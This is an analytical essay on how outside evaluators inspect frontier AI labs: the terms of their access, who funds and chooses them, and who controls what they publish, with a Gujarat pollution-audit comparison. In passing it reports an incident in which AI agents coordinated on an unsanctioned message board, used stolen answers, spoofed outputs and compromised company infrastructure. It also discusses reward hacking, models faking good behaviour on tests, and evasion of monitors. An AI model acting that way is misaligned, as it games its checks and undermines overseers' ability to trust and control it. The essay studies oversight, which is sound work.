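An inspector's level of access also doesn't show how long the inspection lasts or whether the company could deceive the inspector. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by former OpenAI policy adviser Miles Brundage and colleagues, tries to account for both. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. It recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. OpenAI's current agreements all look closer to the bottom of that scale than to the top.

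### METR's desk at Anthropic

Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator differ in both access and publication rights. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. CNA reports that Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face. CNA describes every partnership except METR's as early and with more limited rights, and does not name any evaluator in the middle tier.

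Six METR employees have the most access, with Anthropic laptops, office space and internal systems roughly equivalent to those of the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's staff are allowed to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the risk of misaligned models. This matters more than the laptops because a METR researcher who notices something odd in a report can ask the person who wrote it, without first working out which document to request.

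Customer data, material covered by lawyer-client privilege, and the models' architecture (the design of the network itself) remain closed to inspectors. Each exclusion has an ordinary justification, but each also limits inspection. Without customer data, METR can't independently check how often people misuse Claude or how many cases Anthropic's filters miss. Privilege protects frank legal advice, but a company can put its incident reviews out of inspectors' reach by routing them through its lawyers. The architecture may also matter to safety. An evaluator who relies on the chain of thought would want to know if a new design let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down.

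According to a source cited by CNA, companies' concern for their intellectual property was the sticking point in past dealings between evaluators and the laboratories, because the information that companies value most is often also relevant to risk. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, thinks companies exaggerate this concern. She argues in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also care about their intellectual property. METR now works inside two direct rivals, which makes the companies' fear of leaks more reasonable, but that seems a better argument for strict secrecy rules than for withholding evidence.

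According to Infobae, Anthropic has said that an outside evaluator of frontier models needs four things: enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because the model was pretending to be well behaved; financial and operational independence; access that extends to training and safeguards; and freedom to publish. SecureBio's current terms do not meet the last requirement, because Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes. By Anthropic's own standard, only the upper tiers could amount to a full evaluation.

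### Four agreements at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI divided the work among four organisations and gave each a narrower task. It said in its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Depending on the evaluation, these include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers.

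Apollo Research has the most detailed terms. Its six staff will examine four claims during their four months:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls.
2. Demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's employees were using them.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

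For the first claim, Apollo needs to see what the training rewarded. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will provide relevant code and datasets, share the results of reinforcement-learning runs with rewards and any available reasoning, and let Apollo query checkpoints. This access would reveal far more than any outsider could learn from the finished model. But it covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo would find it hard to tell whether it had done so in a particular case, because rewards and training data are both commercially valuable and the most likely place to find unfavourable evidence.

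OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio. This is a reasonable way to control secrets, but it makes evaluators less likely to hear from a worried engineer, who might not want the company to know about the conversation. A month earlier, METR had published a proposal asking developers for private staff interviews.

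METR's task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and the monitoring records for that run. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities and can repeat its searches and experiments as it learns more. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitors. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. Ideally, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

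*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, to assess how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Reward hacking is when a model earns a reward without doing what the task intended. Transluce, which will run the assessment, will have access to a handful of models and their raw reasoning, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It will also see selected tests, many old transcripts and documents from OpenAI's safety cases.

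Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee if going through the executives isn't enough. Readers and directors can therefore see a refusal, but Transluce still won't have the evidence. With only six weeks to work, a slow answer may have the same effect as a refusal.

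Goodfire's researchers will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, which seems right. It may be very useful for safety but do little to help outsiders check a claim.

| Arrangement | People and time | What the evaluator can see | Main limits |
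|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, since October 2026 | Internal systems roughly equivalent to those of risk-assessment staff; open conversation with employees | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code, training data and rewards | Agreed claims only; OpenAI picks the employees and may withhold material on three grounds |
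| METR at OpenAI | First of two planned assessments | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run; narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests, safety-case documents | OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

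### The dispute over "employee-like"

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to staff. She added that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where employees discuss their work. She asked people to imagine an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and had no Slack.

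Tomek Korbak argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's post an overpromise that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. His criticism carries particular weight because he had been the company's technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators. OpenAI has since fired him and two other safety employees.

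OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors get "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims. OpenAI did not address the point about Slack in the reply as Boise State Public Radio reports it.

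Employees don't see everything either, which weakens "employee-like" as a standard. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI locked its own researchers out of the model mainly responsible. But an employee can usually ask a colleague in another team what happened, and can follow a problem beyond their original task. OpenAI's assessors mostly cannot. Each of the four covers a separate area, and the first round concentrates on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. If the next serious failure starts in, for example, the company's handling of incident reports, none of them is responsible for finding it.

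METR's access at Anthropic is better suited to such surprises. Anthropic's internal systems would normally include staff messaging, though press accounts of the announcement do not mention it. On paper, OpenAI gives more access in one respect, since it offers some assessors source code while Anthropic keeps its architecture closed. The broader access at Anthropic looks more valuable, but it also gives six people a whole company's output to review.

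Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs on this problem: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team that reads incident reports, training records and test results while also designing its own tests to spend most of its capacity keeping up. He would still rather have the arrangement than not. He bases his prediction on other kinds of security audit and had no inside knowledge of METR's work, but the investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports it.

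### Six days with the Hugging Face records

The investigators were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. OpenAI invited them for two days from 29 July, then asked them back twice to deal with unanswered questions, for six days in all. They stayed until ten each night. The Indian Express, which carried the New York Times's account, reports that they could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices. They could presumably write and discuss their findings elsewhere, but they had only those six days with the raw records.

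The investigators' evidence included about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, a figure that Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* repeats from the investigators' report. To read everything on the board in six days, three people would each have had to read about 3,900 items a day, or one every 13 seconds for 14 hours.

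The transcripts, which the report calls "extremely long", added to the reading. At 72 per person per day, they would have filled the same fourteen hours even if each took under twelve minutes.

Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators concluded a manual analysis was "completely infeasible" in the time available. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents and relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This model had taken part in the attack, although Greenblatt puts its share of the activity at roughly 5%. Most of the rest came from an internal model that the investigators could not query.

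The AI readers were poor investigators. Greenblatt wrote in August that their output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", and Mother Jones quotes the report's conclusion that they have significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. Part of the trouble was that no single AI agent could read all the data, so each formed its impressions from a fragment. The rogue agents had also developed jargon that confused the analysis. For example, they called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen a stolen answer and therefore expected the scorer to fail it.

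Wijk described the more worrying fault in The Indian Express, saying the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning. Random mistakes would tend to cancel out over 1,300 transcripts, but a model that keeps accepting the agents' excuses will consistently understate the misconduct. Running the same model again does not help much, because it will probably accept the same excuses.

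The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but according to the report, they might have missed it. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect sabotage from this model, but doubts that the same will be true of later ones. An obvious check would be to use another developer's model, but that might mean giving a competitor's system OpenAI's raw reasoning records, so companies already worried about leaks would have a reason to refuse.

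A small team can learn a lot by sampling, as long as it chooses the sample itself. If 7% of all transcripts contain spoofed outputs, an investigator who reads 40 at random has about a 5% chance (0.93^40) of seeing none, and so would very likely discover the spoofing. But if an event appears in only one transcript out of 1,300, a sample of 40 has a 3% chance of including it. A sample of that size might therefore reveal a common problem but miss the single decision that led to an incident. To find that decision, a person or an automated system has to read nearly all the records.

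The investigators' conclusions also depended on how long they had. Cotra said that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they understood some of the main ideas, such as the complex way the agents had organised themselves, only on the last day. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, their account would have been materially wrong or incomplete, and two days beyond the six might have changed it again.

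OpenAI's terms also limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI had reported that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that a compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The investigators examined neither. They were not to assess the safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or OpenAI's plans to repair the damage. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months in less depth, and the investigators did not check its claims.

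Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the part investigators could study was arguably not the most important, because the compromise of OpenAI's own systems is a better indication of how severe the incident was. Although Redwood had a researcher on the team and would like wider access next time, Greenblatt's list of exclusions supports Shlegeris's point. The investigators did have detailed evidence on the part they could study, from raw reasoning and conversations with staff, and Greenblatt called the arrangement an excellent precedent.

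METR had called for something more ambitious in the week after OpenAI first reported the break-in, before the investigators had finished. The Decoder reports that METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, asking what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. Answering the question about training requires training records. The six-day investigation did not cover these, but OpenAI has now promised Apollo some of them.

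The newer agreements also allow much more time. Six Apollo staff working for four months have roughly 500 person-days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face team. But if one person needed a day to read each very long transcript carefully, 1,300 transcripts would take two and a half times the person-days in Apollo's entire pilot. METR's task at OpenAI covers the company's largest training run, which must have produced far more text than those 1,300 transcripts, so METR's staff will again depend on AI models to decide which transcripts a person should read.

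## Who chooses and pays the inspectors

A bigger team could read more transcripts, but somebody has to pay it, and the company under inspection has both the money and a strong interest in the result. Besides paying fees, the company can make an evaluator dependent by giving it free computing, doing other business with it, hiring its staff, buying it or declining to invite it back. It is hard to tell how much this dependence has affected AI evaluations, because almost nobody re-examines an evaluator's work. Better evidence comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, who reported far more honestly once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

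### Donors, free tokens and a consulting firm

Evaluation is a small industry. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed bodies to verify AI companies' safety, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. If 50 employees each cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, the $71 million would last just under three years.

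Nearly all of METR's money comes from donors. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes an early large grant of about $17 million, which was METR's share of a $38 million award to METR and the research organisation RAND. METR also lists foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters, and it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees.

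METR does accept "significant free tokens", which let it run the companies' models without charge. When it uses these to test a company's model, they are a cost of the inspection, and it would be odd for a charity to pay the company for them. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, so the companies subsidise its ordinary work. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that the free tokens and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to keep up "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR's donors could reduce the problem by paying for the tokens it uses in its ordinary work.

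Transluce has similar terms at OpenAI. It takes no payment for its six-week pilot, and OpenAI covers computing, devices and a temporary workspace. The two organisations intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore have to finish a report on OpenAI while negotiating its next visit.

Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge, and it generally asks for a fair market fee, at least until the field has a better way to fund itself (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It refuses work if payment depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Fees have the advantage of letting the field grow with demand instead of with donations.

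An evaluator that wants repeat business has a financial reason to write a mild report, even if its pay for this year's work doesn't depend on what it finds. Suppose a contract is worth $2 million a year, and the company would renew it with 90% probability after a mild report but only 50% after a harsh one. The harsh report would cost the evaluator an expected $800,000 next year. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?"

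Anthropic pays one of its inspectors directly. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture's Faculty unit would test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in its six months, but this is investment in general capacity, not Accenture's fee. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Accenture may also work for other developers.

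Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. Tom's Guide traces their joint business group to a December 2025 partnership, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to corporate customers. A damning report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. NPR found that neither company's press release had addressed the potential conflict. Since 2002, American law has barred accounting firms from selling many consulting services to the listed companies they audit. Anthropic presents Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as a strength. That knowledge probably helps in testing for misuse by customers, but it seems less relevant to whether a model in training is deceiving its developers.

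AI developers may try to buy evaluators. Mowshowitz relays a report by the technology news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without selling. If the report is right, Goodfire stayed independent despite a strong incentive to sell, since the price was about 70 times METR's $71 million. Other evaluators also have shareholders to satisfy. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds industry-specific tests, announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors will eventually want a return, and an AI developer is one plausible buyer.

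### What the evaluators asked for

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Their minimum financial conditions, quoted in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that the evaluator should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the letter had more than 200 signatories by October and that they also want protection from retaliation.

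Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. METR, Transluce and Apollo appear to meet all the financial conditions, even though Apollo charges fees and the other two don't. The signatories did not restrict ordinary fees, probably because a stricter rule would have excluded some of the few bodies able to do the work, but this leaves the repeat-business problem unsolved. A ban on developers owning evaluators also doesn't stop an evaluator from hoping for a purchase offer.

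Inspectors' job ties to AI companies are harder to regulate, because most people who understand frontier models have worked with the companies or know people who do. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the expertise has probably met the people they assess. METR has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. It discloses the conflicts it cannot remove, and under its new policy it weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias.

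Staff move between evaluators and AI companies in both directions. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced that Tom Cunningham, an economist who had most recently worked at OpenAI, had joined. Former employees may still own shares in the company they left, which Apollo's rule on financial interests would cover, but an evaluator who hopes to join a company next year has no such interest to declare yet.

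The usual way to deal with inspectors taking jobs at bodies they have inspected is a cooling-off period, a fixed time during which they may not do so. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have supervised. Accounting has a related rule: a firm may not audit a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. The rules Apollo has published from its internal policy don't include a cooling-off period.

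Copying the bank examiners' rule would deter some young researchers from evaluation work, because they would be barred from jobs at OpenAI or Anthropic for a year after leaving. Evaluation organizations could compensate by paying well. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which already makes a move to an AI company less tempting, although a base salary doesn't match the shares that a fast-growing company can offer. Donors could also fund a year's pay for evaluators who leave and accept the ban.

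### The power to choose

Evaluators who work unpaid still depend on companies to invite them. Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews, and quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, who says evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood took no money from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but they said that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls when they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stood by its findings. This seems honest and, from their position, quite reasonable, but refusing payment didn't free them from considering how companies would react.

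The power to choose also lets companies set poor terms. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got four, according to its disclosure, as described by NPR. SecureBio reports against AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted. AEF-1 suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit the time it had. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses such terms may get no access, and the company can invite another one.

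Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI must also review and approve the embedded staff, and may screen them for problems of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It is reasonable to check people who can read the reasoning of unreleased models. But a company could use the same process to turn away a persistent critic, and a security objection is difficult for an outsider to contest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to this approval power and to OpenAI's freedom to set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Transluce's terms support the point about approval. Publishing the number of people a company rejects, with the general reason for each, would reveal any pattern without identifying anyone.

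Anthropic has one internal check on selection, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to veto reviewers. An older idea is to move the choice outside the company. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reported on a 2024 letter that asked AI companies to let independent reviewers handle applications for access. This was partly to ease the worry that companies would select their own evaluators. The letter mainly concerned researchers who tested public products and needed protection from account suspension. The choice of evaluator matters more when evaluators get access to unreleased models.

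### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what happens when the inspected party no longer chooses and pays its inspector (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Gujarat requires industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to have a yearly environmental audit. Private auditors visit the plant, measure pollutants in its air and water, and report to the state's pollution regulator. Before the experiment, each plant picked its auditor and paid the fee. The regulator had to approve auditors before they could practise, and it could punish plants that broke the limits, in serious cases by closing them.

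The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years, 2009 and 2010. They assigned 233 plants at random to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
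- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and measured the same pollutants again. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The researchers also did back-checks at plants in the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust that comes out of a chimney, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors were choosing numbers that would pass a plant without attracting attention.

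Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it broke the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the false reports, since the same firms could measure correctly.

Across all pollutants, emissions at plants in the new system then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, a modest average change relative to how widely plants differ from one another. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

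The researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together, and they acknowledged that they cannot say how much each contributed. A reform that copies only the central payment may not have the same effect.

### What a handful of AI companies could copy

The main purpose of assigning auditors by lottery in Gujarat was to stop an auditor's last report from affecting its next job. A lottery can do the same in AI, even though AI has about five leading developers and Gujarat had hundreds of plants. If four evaluators can do an assessment, a random draw gives each a one-in-four chance of getting it, however harsh its last report was.

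Specialisation is the main obstacle to choosing inspectors by lot. Apollo concentrates on scheming and SecureBio on biological threats, so only one or two organisations might be eligible for a particular task. Embedded evaluators also need weeks to learn a company's systems, and much of that knowledge would be lost with a yearly draw. Longer terms, perhaps two or three years with no immediate reappointment, would preserve more of it.

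Secrecy shrinks the pool of evaluators further. According to Reuters, negotiators have discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. If that rule applied to individuals, six-person teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would need 30 different people. METR has fewer than 50 staff, including those in operations and policy. If the rule applied to whole organisations, METR would have to leave either Anthropic or OpenAI.

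Back-checks would transfer better. A second team, with the same access as the first, could reread a random sample of the transcripts that the first team had cleared. If one in ten cleared transcripts contained misconduct that the first team had missed, a sample of 50 would have over a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Back-checks would be especially useful now that AI models do much of the reading and tend to accept other models' excuses. The UK AI Security Institute could do the checking because the companies don't pay it, although it also helps fund METR.

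Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would be much harder. In Gujarat, a second person could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the numbers. Two AI evaluators may read the same reasoning and disagree about whether a model was scheming, and no instrument can settle it. A second evaluator can check facts, such as whether a monitor was running, but probably not overall judgements. Evaluators also have no equivalent of the legal limit on particulates until the companies or a government set one, and outside Europe few are backed by a regulator that companies would fear.

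Central payment needs neither a large pool nor an agreed measurement, so it is the easiest part to copy.

### Levies, lotteries, registers and donors

| Funding and selection | Who pays the evaluator | Who picks it | What a harsh report puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company hires its own evaluator | The company | The company | The next contract and any other business |
| Register of approved auditors | The company | The company, from a list | The next contract |
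| Donor funding | Foundations and individuals | The company decides whom to admit | Future access |
| Pooled levy alone | All developers, through a fund | The company | Future access |
| Pooled levy with public assignment | All developers, through a fund | A public body, by lot where it can | Little that the company controls |

California has now set up a register of auditors, which can exclude incompetent or dishonest firms. A register would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, where the auditors who passed dirty plants already had official approval. Freedman's proposal for licensed "independent verification organisations" goes further, since the government would also authorise them to test companies against safety criteria. He told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep the companies' favour. The FRONTIER Act would bring such bodies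 into federal law, and OpenAI has told one of the bill's sponsors that it supports the provision. Licensing could stop the worst rubber-stamping if the government withdrew licences after bad work. But if companies still chose among the licence-holders, each body would have a reason to be a little more lenient than its competitors.

Under Illinois's audit law, large developers will hire their own auditors (MINT Lab, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, which promotes frontier AI auditing, endorsed the bill. A compulsory audit is better than none, but the hiring arrangement looks a lot like Gujarat's before the experiment. The state could still assign auditors to companies or add back-checks before the first audits begin in 2028.

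A pooled levy would raise enough money with little burden on the companies. At 0.1% of revenue, a company with sales of $20 billion would pay $20 million a year, more than METR's total contributions in 2024. The levy would have to count only AI revenue, because otherwise Google's advertising sales would make it pay for nearly all of the fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund because many assessors are small and could become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic says that long-term funding "should come from pooled or government sources". Companies could start a voluntary fund without waiting for a law, but any company could leave when it dislikes a report, and if the contributors also run the fund, they could steer money away from evaluators who criticize them.

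That is why the levy works best when a public body assigns the evaluators. The idea has some precedent in law, since the European Commission can appoint its own experts. But public assignment would give evaluators a reason to please whoever runs the public body. A lottery also reduces that risk, provided officials can't secretly change the list of entrants.

The field now relies on donor funding, which keeps an evaluator's income independent of the company it evaluates. METR can publish an unwelcome finding about OpenAI without losing income. But people who fund research on catastrophic risks from AI mostly believe that the risks are serious, so an evaluator might feel some pressure to find them, the opposite of the pressure a company's fee would create. METR's published methods let others check for this bias, and so far there is little sign of it.

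Critics have instead attacked METR for being too close to a company. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP. METR's donation rule covers employees of frontier companies but does not mention investors. Jane Street, whose staff include METR donors, invested in Anthropic in 2025. This doesn't show that anyone influenced a report, and an investment by a donor's employer is a fairly distant connection. METR could still answer much of the criticism by extending the rule to people with large holdings in a company it assesses, but it would then have to turn away some of the wealthy technology investors most willing to pay for this work.

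## Who controls what is published

An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still need its permission to publish. Companies that open their private records to evaluators nearly always keep a redaction right, which lets them remove information from the report before publication. Some companies also require approval of the whole report or prohibit evaluators from covering certain subjects. In return, evaluators usually ask for meta-transparency, the right to say publicly what the company did not show them or let them publish, and how this affects their conclusions.

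### From the evaluator's notes to the board

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI tells an embedded evaluator that a test for deception was not working when an unreleased model passed it. The evaluator writes this down, looks for evidence in old transcripts, and puts the finding in a draft report.

The company reads the draft before publication. This helps even a strict evaluator, because an engineer may have given the evaluator wrong information, or someone may have fixed a test and run it again. But the company also marks what it wants removed. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI receives the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That category covers nearly every new finding, because evaluators go inside a company to learn things that are not public.

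Transluce can dispute a redaction through the same process it uses for disputes over access, which ends with the board's Safety and Security Committee. When it publishes, it can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The committee also receives the complete, unredacted findings and can halt a release, so it could act on a finding that the public never sees.

In this example, though, Transluce could not publish the finding at all, because its agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep an unreleased model secret, but after the summer's incidents, outsiders have most reason to worry about these models. The announcement does not address whether Transluce may publish such results once OpenAI has released the model. Allowing that would do OpenAI little harm, since secrecy about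 a product loses much of its value at launch.

Apollo Research would face a different obstacle because the information came from an engineer. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming what the evaluator learned. Apollo could look for the fault in the test's code or results. If it found nothing, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

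This rule has some merit, because engineers sometimes repeat gossip or misunderstand another team's work, and an attestation commits the company to a statement it may later have to defend. But the rule also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm an account that embarrasses it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could hardly describe the subject in detail without publishing what the engineer said, so readers would learn that something was missing but not how serious it was.

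OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to UA.News, Apollo is free to publish its own conclusions, while OpenAI can limit the evidence offered for them. Apollo might therefore report that OpenAI's training had rewarded subversion but be unable to publish any examples. OpenAI could then publicly dispute the conclusion while holding the evidence that would settle it. A fairer rule would bar the company from redacting evidence for any finding it publicly disputes.

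### Anthropic's three sets of publication rights

At Anthropic, an evaluator's freedom to publish depends on its tier. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic approved SecureBio's pilot review, but readers see only the reviews that Anthropic approved, so they can't tell whether it has blocked any.

In the middle tier, evaluators don't need approval. Anthropic can still redact, but the evaluators can challenge the redactions publicly, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

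METR's embedded team, in the top tier, has similar publication rights. Anthropic, quoted in Infobae, says it cannot veto publication and can only require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover. METR is in a stronger position than Transluce because it can complain in public without first persuading an executive or a director.

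Press accounts give only part of the list of categories that Anthropic may redact, so it is unclear how narrow they are. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR is not supposed to see those, so redacting them would remove little except what its staff learned by accident. But Anthropic also gives information about computing and training as examples of what it cannot share publicly. If the categories include these too, Anthropic could remove much of the evidence that matters most to risk.

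The summer pilot at OpenAI, in which METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the company's monitoring system, was the least transparent of the recent arrangements. CNA reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, though they said they expected more transparency in future. Withholding the details was reasonable, because a precise account of how to evade a monitor would help an attacker, and perhaps a model that read it. But that does not justify hiding the number of redactions or the general subject of each.

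| Arrangement | What the company controls | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lowest tier, such as SecureBio | Approval of the publication | Anthropic must approve the text |
| Anthropic's middle tier | Redactions | Can challenge them publicly |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Can describe them and say whether they were justified |
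| METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic | Redaction of any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted, and whether findings depended on it |
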